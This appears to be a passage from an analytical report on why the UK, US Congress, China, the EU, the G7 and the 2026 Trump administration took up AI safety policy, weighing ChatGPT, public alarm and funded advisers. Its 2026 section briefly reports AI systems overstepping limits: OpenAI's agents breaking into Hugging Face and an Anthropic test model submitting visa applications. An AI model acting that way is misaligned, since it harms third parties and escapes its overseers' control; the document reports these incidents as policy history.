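Haydn Belfield, who works at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and identifies as an effective altruist, thinks Britain changed course because "the world's gotten worse". Groups like his had petitioned the government for years about pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. Ministers became more receptive in 2023, but he said, "I'm not sure we've gotten any better at it."

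It suited him to say so because it made his field look less like a conspiracy, though it also meant giving up credit for the field's greatest success. The earlier record supports him. In 2021, the same arguments had led only to a passage near the end of the National AI Strategy proposing future work on catastrophic risks. In *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), its reply to the white paper, CLTR also pointed to a change in circumstances, telling the department that "a lot has happened in the world of AI since March".

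If the lobbying stayed much the same, it can't by itself explain why policy changed in 2023, but it may still have been necessary. A minister who became worried in May could turn to people who had spent years thinking about what governments should do, and some of them could start work within weeks. Belfield also slightly understates his colleagues' influence that summer, when Clifford was a sympathetic adviser and Downing Street was listening to them. They had more access than ever before, though they gained most of it after the government had begun to change its mind.

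Without ChatGPT there would almost certainly have been no summit. But Britain had already responded to ChatGPT in April, with £100 million intended mostly to promote growth. The pause letter and Hogarth's article were both public by then. Unless the April announcement merely carried out plans from the March Budget, ministers still wanted mainly to build and buy AI after seeing the chatbot, the letter and the article. A month later, Sunak discussed existential threats with three chief executives.

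In May 2023, Hinton left Google, Altman testified to the Senate, and the leaders of the G7 discussed AI in Hiroshima. The New Statesman wrote in June that the government had begun to brief journalists about a harder line as some scientists issued "apocalyptic warnings" and people panicked about ChatGPT. Clifford was advising Sunak in the same weeks. Clifford may have persuaded the prime minister, or newspaper coverage may already have done so. Any briefing papers Sunak took to Hiroshima might show which.

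## Congress, where funded advisers worked and no statute followed

Members of Congress heard the same public warnings in 2023 as the White House, and several senators had AI advisers paid with Open Philanthropy money. Yet Congress passed no general law on AI safety that year or the next. Congress is therefore a case where public alarm and private advice were both present but legislation did not follow.

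The lack of a statute can show that alarm and advice weren't sufficient to produce one. It is weaker evidence that they had no effect, since they may have moved Congress part of the way towards a law.

### Schumer's early start

Congress took an interest in AI before either letter appeared. In January 2023, Rep. Ted Lieu of California wrote in the New York Times that he was "freaked out" by unregulated AI, and mentioned self-driving vehicles and facial recognition (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2023). Three days later he introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had written at his request.

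Chuck Schumer, who as Senate majority leader controlled what the Senate voted on, led the most important effort. He announced it on 13 April, fifteen days after newspapers covered the pause letter. The announcement, Senate Democrats' *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*, says he had been circulating a framework "for months", but a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2023) that he had done so "in recent weeks". Politicians like to appear to have acted early, so the source's account may be closer to the truth, but even by that account Schumer had probably started before the letter was public.

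Schumer named China's new draft rules as the "wake-up call" and didn't mention the pause letter. He wanted companies to disclose who had trained a system, where its data came from and how it reached its answers. He also wanted independent experts to test systems before release. The pause letter had asked for similar outside audits, but others had asked for such tests too.

Schumer gave his main speech on AI on 21 June, three weeks after the extinction statement came out. *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a ‘moment of revolution’* (Jalonick, 2023) quotes him listing job losses, misinformation, new weapons and "the risk of being unable to manage this new technology altogether". The statement may have influenced the last item. But he had already spoken in April of preventing "potentially catastrophic damage", and most of his goals in June were about elections, workers and intellectual property.

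### Altman before the Senate

Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Todd Young and Mike Rounds, both Republicans, had agreed to work with Schumer before Sam Altman of OpenAI testified on 16 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. The four first met the day after the hearing. Because they had already agreed to work together, Altman's testimony can't have created the group, though the senators knew he would testify.

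The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing a clone of his voice reading a speech written by ChatGPT. The senior Republican, Josh Hawley, said that "a year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing", because the technology had not yet reached the public. His remark directly supports the view that the hearing took place because of ChatGPT.

*Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, also shows how little some senators were thinking about extinction. Blumenthal read out Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, then pointed out that jobs were not Altman's worst fear.

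Altman suggested licences and tests for models above a certain level of capability. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Senators from both parties, including Lindsey Graham and Cory Booker, liked the idea of a new federal agency for AI, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

On 8 September Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework that went further than anything the White House would do. An independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and people harmed by AI could sue the companies. The senators still had to turn the framework into a bill and find votes for it.

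Five days later, Schumer held the first of nine closed "insight forums", with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates among the guests. Schumer and Rounds said that the Republican leaders of both chambers supported the effort, according to News From The States' *U.S. Senate to examine AI’s wide-ranging impact, Schumer and Rounds say*. Supporting a discussion did not commit those leaders to legislation. Grisales (2023) reported that week in *Sen. Schumer hopes legislation regulating AI can pass a divided Congress* that Kevin McCarthy, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed a new agency for AI.

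### The Horizon fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains specialists in AI and biotechnology, then pays them to work in government or at think tanks for a year or two. It began as Open Philanthropy's own fellowship programme. Open Philanthropy listed 15 fellows in the first class, which started in 2022. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and only two to Congress, where one worked with Heinrich and the other with a Senate Commerce subcommittee. The class cost Open Philanthropy about $2.9 million.

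Horizon then became an independent non-profit with several donors. The largest known gift in 2023 was $11.8 million from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, according to the Washington Examiner. Most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000, as Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

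Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Its findings, summarised by Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, included fellows in these four Senate offices, where they worked on AI or a closely related subject:

| Senator | Part in AI legislation in 2023 | Earlier interest in AI |
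| --- | --- | --- |
| Martin Heinrich | Member of Schumer's group | Co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019 |
| Todd Young | Member of Schumer's group | Co-sponsored an AI bill in 2017 |
| Mike Rounds | Member of Schumer's group | Senior Republican on a cybersecurity panel since 2017 |
| Richard Blumenthal | Chaired the Altman hearing and proposed licensing | Had worked on online privacy and child safety |

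Other fellows worked for the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee.

Fellows in Congress had opportunities to influence bills. In its original advertisement, Open Philanthropy said they would research policy, educate members, draft legislation and prepare for hearings. But they couldn't introduce bills or vote on them, and the senators they worked for could ignore them.

The dates also limit what the fellows can have caused. In an August 2023 post reproduced by the Daily Caller News Foundation, Horizon wrote that its 2023 fellows were starting work that summer. None of the first class had started with Young, Rounds or Blumenthal, so those senators' fellows most likely arrived after Schumer's group had formed and Altman had testified. Heinrich's fellow came earlier, but three years after Heinrich had co-founded the caucus. The fellows may have influenced details from the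 summer onwards. Blumenthal's fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, could have worked on the licensing plan, though Blumenthal had already heard the idea from Altman.

### Who should pay for expertise

Politico described the fellows as part of an influence network pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks. Critics feared that this would distract Congress from rules that would constrain companies sooner. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called it a conflict of interest.

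Stretton describes Open Philanthropy as part of the industry. The foundation did have ties to it, having committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. But Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy told Politico that rules for the most advanced models would fall mainly on rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought that limiting who could work on risky AI would protect those companies. Licences could both burden the leading companies and protect them, by imposing costs that smaller rivals couldn't afford.

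Horizon replied that it took no policy positions, that senators' offices decided what fellows worked on, and that it refused money from donors who wanted particular policies. Zwetsloot said he had run the project independently from the start. That may well be true, but Open Philanthropy's first call for applicants asked for people with an interest or expertise in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology. As with RAND, the funder may simply have picked people who already shared its concerns. Still, people can be interested in long-term effects without believing in extinction, and the Washington Examiner reports that some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments.

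The offices could settle part of this by saying what their fellows drafted. When the Examiner asked Senator Jim Banks in 2025 whether his Horizon fellow had helped shape a bill on chip exports, his office didn't respond.

Congress did need the help. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors, quotes Ted Cruz as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI. TechCongress also placed fellows there, and its *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023) gives a target of 24 technologists in Congress that year. Stretton's objection concerns who pays the fellows, so it would remain even if every fellow were scrupulous. Congress could answer it by paying for its own experts.

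### Too many people could say no

A bill needs support from committees and leaders in both chambers, a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature. Political scientists call those who can block it "veto players". In 2023 Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate. The House removed Speaker Kevin McCarthy on 3 October and went three weeks without a replacement, while the White House was finishing its executive order on AI.

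Suppose, using invented figures, that a bill needs five veto players to agree, and that alarm and advice raise each one's chance of agreeing from 50 to 80 per cent. If they decide independently, the bill's chance of passing rises from about 3 to 33 per cent. The chance of an executive order, which needs only one person's agreement, rises from 50 to 80 per cent. The same influence on each person would therefore usually produce an executive order but not a law. On these figures, the absence of a statute is only about 1.4 times as likely if alarm and advice had no effect as if they had this one (97 per cent divided by 67), so it is weak evidence that they had none.

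The record fits the general argument, although real politicians often follow their party leaders instead of deciding independently. The privacy bill of 2022 had already failed after nearly unanimous support in committee. Dick Durbin, the chairman of the Judiciary Committee, said at the Altman hearing that the Senate's purpose was to "slow things down" and not "react to public sentiment". Few subjects alarm voters more than the abuse of children online, but Durbin said the problem had gone almost two decades without attention. His committee had just approved four bills on it.

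Schumer and Young had passed the CHIPS and Science Act under the same Senate rules in 2022. But Democrats then controlled the House, and legislators had worked on chips for years. The act also gave companies money, while a licensing law would have cost them money.

### Opposition and relief

Opposing lobbyists may have mattered more than the number of veto players. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, which excerpts Politico's 2024 reporting, describes a loose campaign by IBM, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch against strict rules. Lieu, who had been "freaked out" in 2023, now wanted to know "what is the threat or the harm" before legislating. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the House's AI task force, called licences "the wrong path" after months of conversations with IBM and its allies.

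The campaign seems to have grown too late to be the main reason nothing passed in 2023, although IBM had opposed regulating the technology itself since the May hearing. The campaign explains 2024 better, but Lieu and Obernolte may have changed their minds, or become more confident in their doubts, because a year had passed without a disaster.

The executive order may also have made a law seem less urgent. The best evidence comes from Young, who told Politico in 2024 that people who learned about the models became more comfortable that "the steps our government has already taken are by-and-large appropriate". But Schumer had predicted in July 2023 that a legislative package would come within "months", and he still had none when Biden signed the order on 30 October, so the order can't explain that delay. If the order had reduced the pressure for a law, Trump's revocation of it in January 2025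 should have restored that pressure, yet no general law followed that year. This is a weak test, because Republicans by then controlled both chambers and the White House.

In July 2023 Senators Heinrich, Young, Rounds and Booker introduced a bill to give researchers shared access to computing power and data. AI companies had little reason to fight it because it placed no new burden on them, but it still didn't become law. This is some evidence that opposition from lobbyists doesn't fully explain why Congress passed no statute. It isn't evidence against the explanation that Biden's order eased the pressure on Congress to act, because the order had started a pilot version of the same scheme.

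Private records could better show why Congress passed no statute. Party leaders count votes before they bring a bill to the floor, and a count showing 60 senators in favour while the Speaker refused to act would suggest that veto players blocked the bill. Dated drafts that lost their licensing clauses after meetings with IBM or Meta would point to lobbying. The best evidence that the executive order eased the pressure to legislate would be a sponsor's email from November 2023 proposing to stop work because of it.

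In May 2024 Schumer's group, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a roadmap instead of a bill. The group wrote that it had always meant to complement the committees, since AI didn't fit within any one of them. National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away* reported that the four senators had left most of the work of writing a bill to those committees, whose members could block it.

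### One signature at the White House

Schumer announced his AI effort three weeks before the White House met the heads of the AI companies, but he had held only two of his nine forums when Biden signed the order. He cared about the subject, so lack of interest doesn't explain why Congress passed no statute.

Some of the advice was also the same. Jason Matheny of RAND had proposed the main elements of the reporting rule to senators in April, but the White House, not Congress, adopted them. At the White House, a few senior officials could agree on the text and take it to one person for approval, so an adviser had few people to convince. In Congress, an adviser who had convinced four senators still needed the support of 56 more, and then of the House.

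To move this quickly, the White House accepted weaker measures. Biden could make developers report on their models but couldn't create the licensing body that Blumenthal and Hawley wanted.

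## Comparison cases: China, the European Union, the G7 and Washington in 2026

If ChatGPT alone caused the surge, other governments should have reacted too, including those that the letter-writers and their allies had hardly reached. Several governments acted within weeks of one another in the spring of 2023, but none began by addressing weapons or loss of control.

### China's second set of rules

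OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China, but Chinese companies hurried to build rivals. On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI. Hogan Lovells' *China’s proposals to regulate generative AI* attributes the draft to the sudden popularity of chatbots, including new ones from Baidu and Alibaba. *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a forum of specialists published by Stanford's DigiChina, also links the draft to the "sensation" over ChatGPT. Both infer the motive from the date, which seems fair because the regulator's previous rules on AI-generated content had been in force for only three months.

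Those earlier rules count against a strong version of the ChatGPT explanation. Chinese officials signed them on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released the chatbot. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) traces them to face-swap videos that had caught the public's attention some years before. The rules already covered machine-written text and required watermarks. China was therefore regulating this technology anyway, and ChatGPT explains at most why it did so again so soon.

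The April draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023), required generated content to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and barred it from calling for the overthrow of the socialist system. Companies also had to prevent discrimination, use lawful training data and collect their users' real identities. If a chatbot produced banned content, its provider had three months to retrain it not to do so again.

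Companies had to submit a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. The regulator took this assessment from its existing rules for internet services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people, so it was about political stability, even though it sounds like the testing that American companies promised in July. The rule that came closest to addressing hacking required companies to cut off users who wrote malicious software.

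China Law Translate's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) dates the final rules to 10 July, eleven days before the White House announced the voluntary commitments. Officials had dropped the draft's fines and three-month deadline and exempted systems that companies didn't offer to the public. They added nothing about extreme risks, although both open letters had come out by then.

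The warnings had probably reached China. Sheehan found that Chinese academics, journalists and companies followed foreign debates closely and adapted ideas from them. One of the academics he lists, Zeng Yi, signed the extinction statement. But the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says controlling information is a central goal of all three of China's main rules on algorithms and AI, and a warning about extinction was of little use to regulators for that purpose.

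Public alarm could change Chinese rules when it concerned a more immediate problem. A 2020 magazine article about food delivery workers, whose apps set them dangerous schedules, caused an outcry. Within a year, according to Sheehan, regulators had added protections for these workers to rules they were already preparing on recommendation algorithms. The article drew on research by Chinese sociologists, so here too it is hard to separate the public's influence from the experts'. The outcry affected what the rules covered, but regulators had decided to write them because of older worries about online news.

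### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority objected that the company had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models, that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that nothing kept young children from using it. OpenAI had also leaked some users' data ten days earlier. The company restored the service on 28 April, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

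The authority issued the order one day after the pause letter became public, but its reasons were unrelated to the letter's main argument. In February it had acted against Replika, a companion chatbot, partly to protect children.

Of all the measures of 2023, this one fits the ChatGPT explanation best. But the authority was doing its ordinary job of enforcing a privacy law in force since 2018, and it didn't need a new statute or a minister's approval. So its order doesn't show that a popular chatbot would have led a president or a prime minister to do anything new.

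### The European Parliament and the 10^25 threshold

The European Union had been working on its AI Act since 2021. National governments agreed on their version on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. It included provisions on general-purpose AI that they had been discussing for about a year, so ChatGPT can't have inspired those provisions.

Parliament went further on 14 June 2023, when it voted by 499 to 28 for a version with separate duties for the makers of foundation models. It would have required them to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and makers of generative systems to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. The responsible committees had approved the text on 11 May, before the extinction statement but after the parliamentarians' reply to the pause letter.

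The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had lobbied in Brussels since 2021 for the Act to cover general-purpose systems. The EU is therefore a poor example of a government without advisers, but it helps show what advisers could achieve by themselves. Parliament did add general-purpose models to the law, but mostly to address the kinds of harm the Act already covered.

The rules on extreme risks came at the end of the negotiations. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on foundation models with codes of conduct, a proposal that suited European developers such as the French start-up Mistral. The 8 December deal kept binding duties and added a compute threshold. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

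Most outside estimates put GPT-4 above the European threshold, which was a tenth of the American one. In October, European negotiators were already discussing a special tier for the most capable models, so they didn't simply take the idea from Biden's order.

### How the G7 took up the American list

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, launched the Hiroshima AI process on 20 May 2023. They asked ministers to discuss generative AI by the end of the year. Their list of suggested subjects included copyright, transparency and disinformation, but not weapons.

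On 30 October 2023, the G7 published a code of conduct for AI developers. The code asks companies to look for ways a model could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, assist hackers, or copy itself. This very closely follows the voluntary commitments that the White House announced in July. Both texts describe models that might "lower barriers to entry" for weapons development, and both mention self-replication. The White House said in its announcement that the commitments would support Japan's leadership of the G7's Hiroshima process.

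The same list then appears in the EU's AI Act. Recital 110, part of the explanatory text at the beginning of the Act, covers weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves, and openly attributes the concern to what "international approaches have so far identified".

The shared use of "self-replicating" is unusually good evidence about content, because officials in Washington, Tokyo and Brussels are unlikely to have separately come up with such an odd phrase within five months. It doesn't show who first gave the phrase to the White House, but it means that whoever did also influenced a good part of what other governments wrote.

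### Similar dates, different subjects

| Measure | Date in 2023 | Main risks | Contact with the letters or the same advisers | Tests for catastrophic risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy's order on ChatGPT | 30 March | Personal data, children | None known | No |
| China's rules | Draft 11 April, final 10 July | Political content, false information, personal data | Indirect, through academics | No |
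| Launch of the Hiroshima process | 20 May | Copyright, disinformation | Possible, through American and British officials | No |
| European Parliament's version of the AI Act | 14 June | Rights, safety, democracy | Direct | Only in general terms |
| G7 code of conduct | 30 October | The above, plus weapons, hacking and self-replication | Through the American commitments | Yes |
| Final deal on the AI Act | 8 December | Rights, plus "systemic risk" | Direct, and through the G7 | Yes, above the threshold |

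The dates support the view that ChatGPT, perhaps with help from GPT-4, put AI on the agenda. Governments as different as China's and Italy's acted within two weeks of each other, and it's hard to think of another common cause. But the content of the measures doesn't support the stronger claim that ChatGPT alone would have produced the American and British ones. Governments acting on their own applied their existing concerns to the new product. An American order written that way would probably have resembled the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, with provisions on watermarking added.

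Tests for catastrophic risk entered these texts only after the seven companies had agreed on them with the White House. That fits the private-advice explanation, but the location of the laboratories could also explain it. The most capable models came from American companies and from DeepMind in London, and a government with such companies on its territory has more reason to test for extreme dangers and more chance of being allowed to. The advisers were also strongest in the United States and Britain, so the comparison can't fully separate their influence from the laboratories' location.

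Some of the six measures also influenced others, so they amount to fewer than six independent cases. The G7 and the EU took part of their text from the Americans, and Chuck Schumer had called China's draft a wake-up call. More seriously, all six come from governments that acted. India had a very large number of ChatGPT users, yet in April 2023 its technology ministry told parliament that it wasn't considering a law on AI. This suggests that ChatGPT alone wasn't enough to make a government act.

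### Washington and Mythos

The second Trump administration is a later test case, since its officials were much less sympathetic to regulation than Biden's. In February 2025, a month after the administration revoked Biden's executive order, Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris against overregulating AI.

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company declined to release it publicly. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) reports that a White House briefing helped alarm Vance. He then told the heads of the largest AI companies on a call that such models threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the call and warned leading bankers about Mythos. Dario Amodei of Anthropic met Bessent and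 the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the same month.

Around the end of April, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for an executive order, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The options included a formal government review of all new models and a weaker system that would let the government see models first but not block them. On 5 May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new testing agreements between the Commerce Department and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Biden's officials had signed similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024.

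The next day Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said that future models might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). If the White House had required this, it would have gone much further than Biden did.

### The order gets weaker

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but put it off, saying he didn't like "certain aspects". The delay reportedly followed calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had led the administration's hands-off AI policy (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Sacks had said on his podcast that people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat" and that he didn't think it was one.

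On 2 June, Trump signed a narrower version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order ruled out any reading that would allow mandatory licensing.

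After Mythos, the US government asked to see the most powerful AI models before their release, a change for an administration that had spent a year removing rules on AI. The order demanded little, however, and some analysts thought little had changed. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that even the abandoned version had only proposed voluntary sharing, and concludes that Mythos had done "very little to change the overall approach".

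Officials went through the resulting framework with companies on 4 August but decided not to publish it. Forlini (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. According to Axios, the framework excluded open models, which anyone can download, and did not clearly define which capabilities or security risks would bring a model under review. The administration had been promoting American open models for reasons other than fear of hacking, and seems to have given those reasons priority. Fear of hacking can't explain the exclusion, since criminals can use an open model without anyone watching.

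### What came first in 2026

Vance's alarm, the call and the plans for an order all followed the new capability within about a month. The Decoder, summarising the New York Times, also dates the administration's reversal to April and names Mythos as the trigger.

However, a source told Axios for *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) that a testing framework had been in the works before Mythos. That framework was for security tests of AI that federal, state and local governments would use themselves, which is different from the plan to review models before their general release. Still, some officials were already thinking about testing, which probably made it easier to move quickly.

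Private briefing came second and informed the people who could act. The Wall Street Journal's reporters don't say who briefed Vance. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, and it had something to gain, since it was in a long feud with the administration and had favoured federal rules more than its rivals did. But it had been arguing for such rules for years, and the new factor in April was that it had a model that could break into computer systems.

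The clearest case of one person persuading another comes from the side that wanted less regulation. If the reports about Sacks and the technology leaders are correct, their advice reached the president himself, and a few phone calls delayed a presidential order and helped to weaken it. Private advice in 2026 therefore pushed both for and against regulation.

Public concern is the hardest of the three possible causes to assess. Mythos was in the news from the day Anthropic announced it, so officials could have been responding to the coverage as well as to the briefing. But no open letter or poll appears in these accounts as a reason for the order, and Vance talked about banks and water plants rather than voters. Groups that wanted stricter rules welcomed the change in May, after the White House had begun it.

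### After the Hugging Face attack

Public warnings were more prominent in the autumn. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and several company heads had called for slower development, Amodei most insistently. At the end of September six companies signed a joint commitment at the White House to monitor their models, hire independent auditors and have board committees review their controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, links the commitment to both the incidents and the calls for a slowdown. Because the two came so close together, nobody can say which of them prompted Trump to act.

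The result looks much like July 2023. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both times, and neither set of promises had any means of enforcement. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the new ones "a start", as Jeff Zients had called the old ones. Congress again could not agree on a law, and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, described consensus as "elusive".

Another incident had a more direct effect. A model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). This prompted the first action of the AI task force that Trump announced on 4 October, whose members include Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force told laboratories to report such incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day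 clock*), although the administration had earlier abolished Biden's reporting rule.

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines for their September promises (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire auditors by 31 December and set standards for their internal controls in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

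### Mythos and ChatGPT compared

The events of 2026 make it more believable that a new model can, on its own, prompt a government to act, even one that dislikes regulation. They are not a clean test, because officials had more to build on than in 2023. The Commerce Department already had agreements to test models, and The Decoder reports that the White House was using Britain's system as a template. That system grew out of the Taskforce and the institute that Sunak founded in 2023. Without them, Vance might have been just as alarmed but known much less about how to respond.

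Mythos was also a different kind of evidence from ChatGPT. It could hack, and the order of June 2026 is almost entirely about hacking, so officials could see the connection without a theory of future AI. ChatGPT wrote fluently, made up facts and used people's data, and the Italian and Chinese measures of spring 2023 dealt with those things. But ChatGPT couldn't build a biological weapon or escape human control, so in 2023 somebody had to explain to officials why they should prepare for abilities that models didn't yet have.
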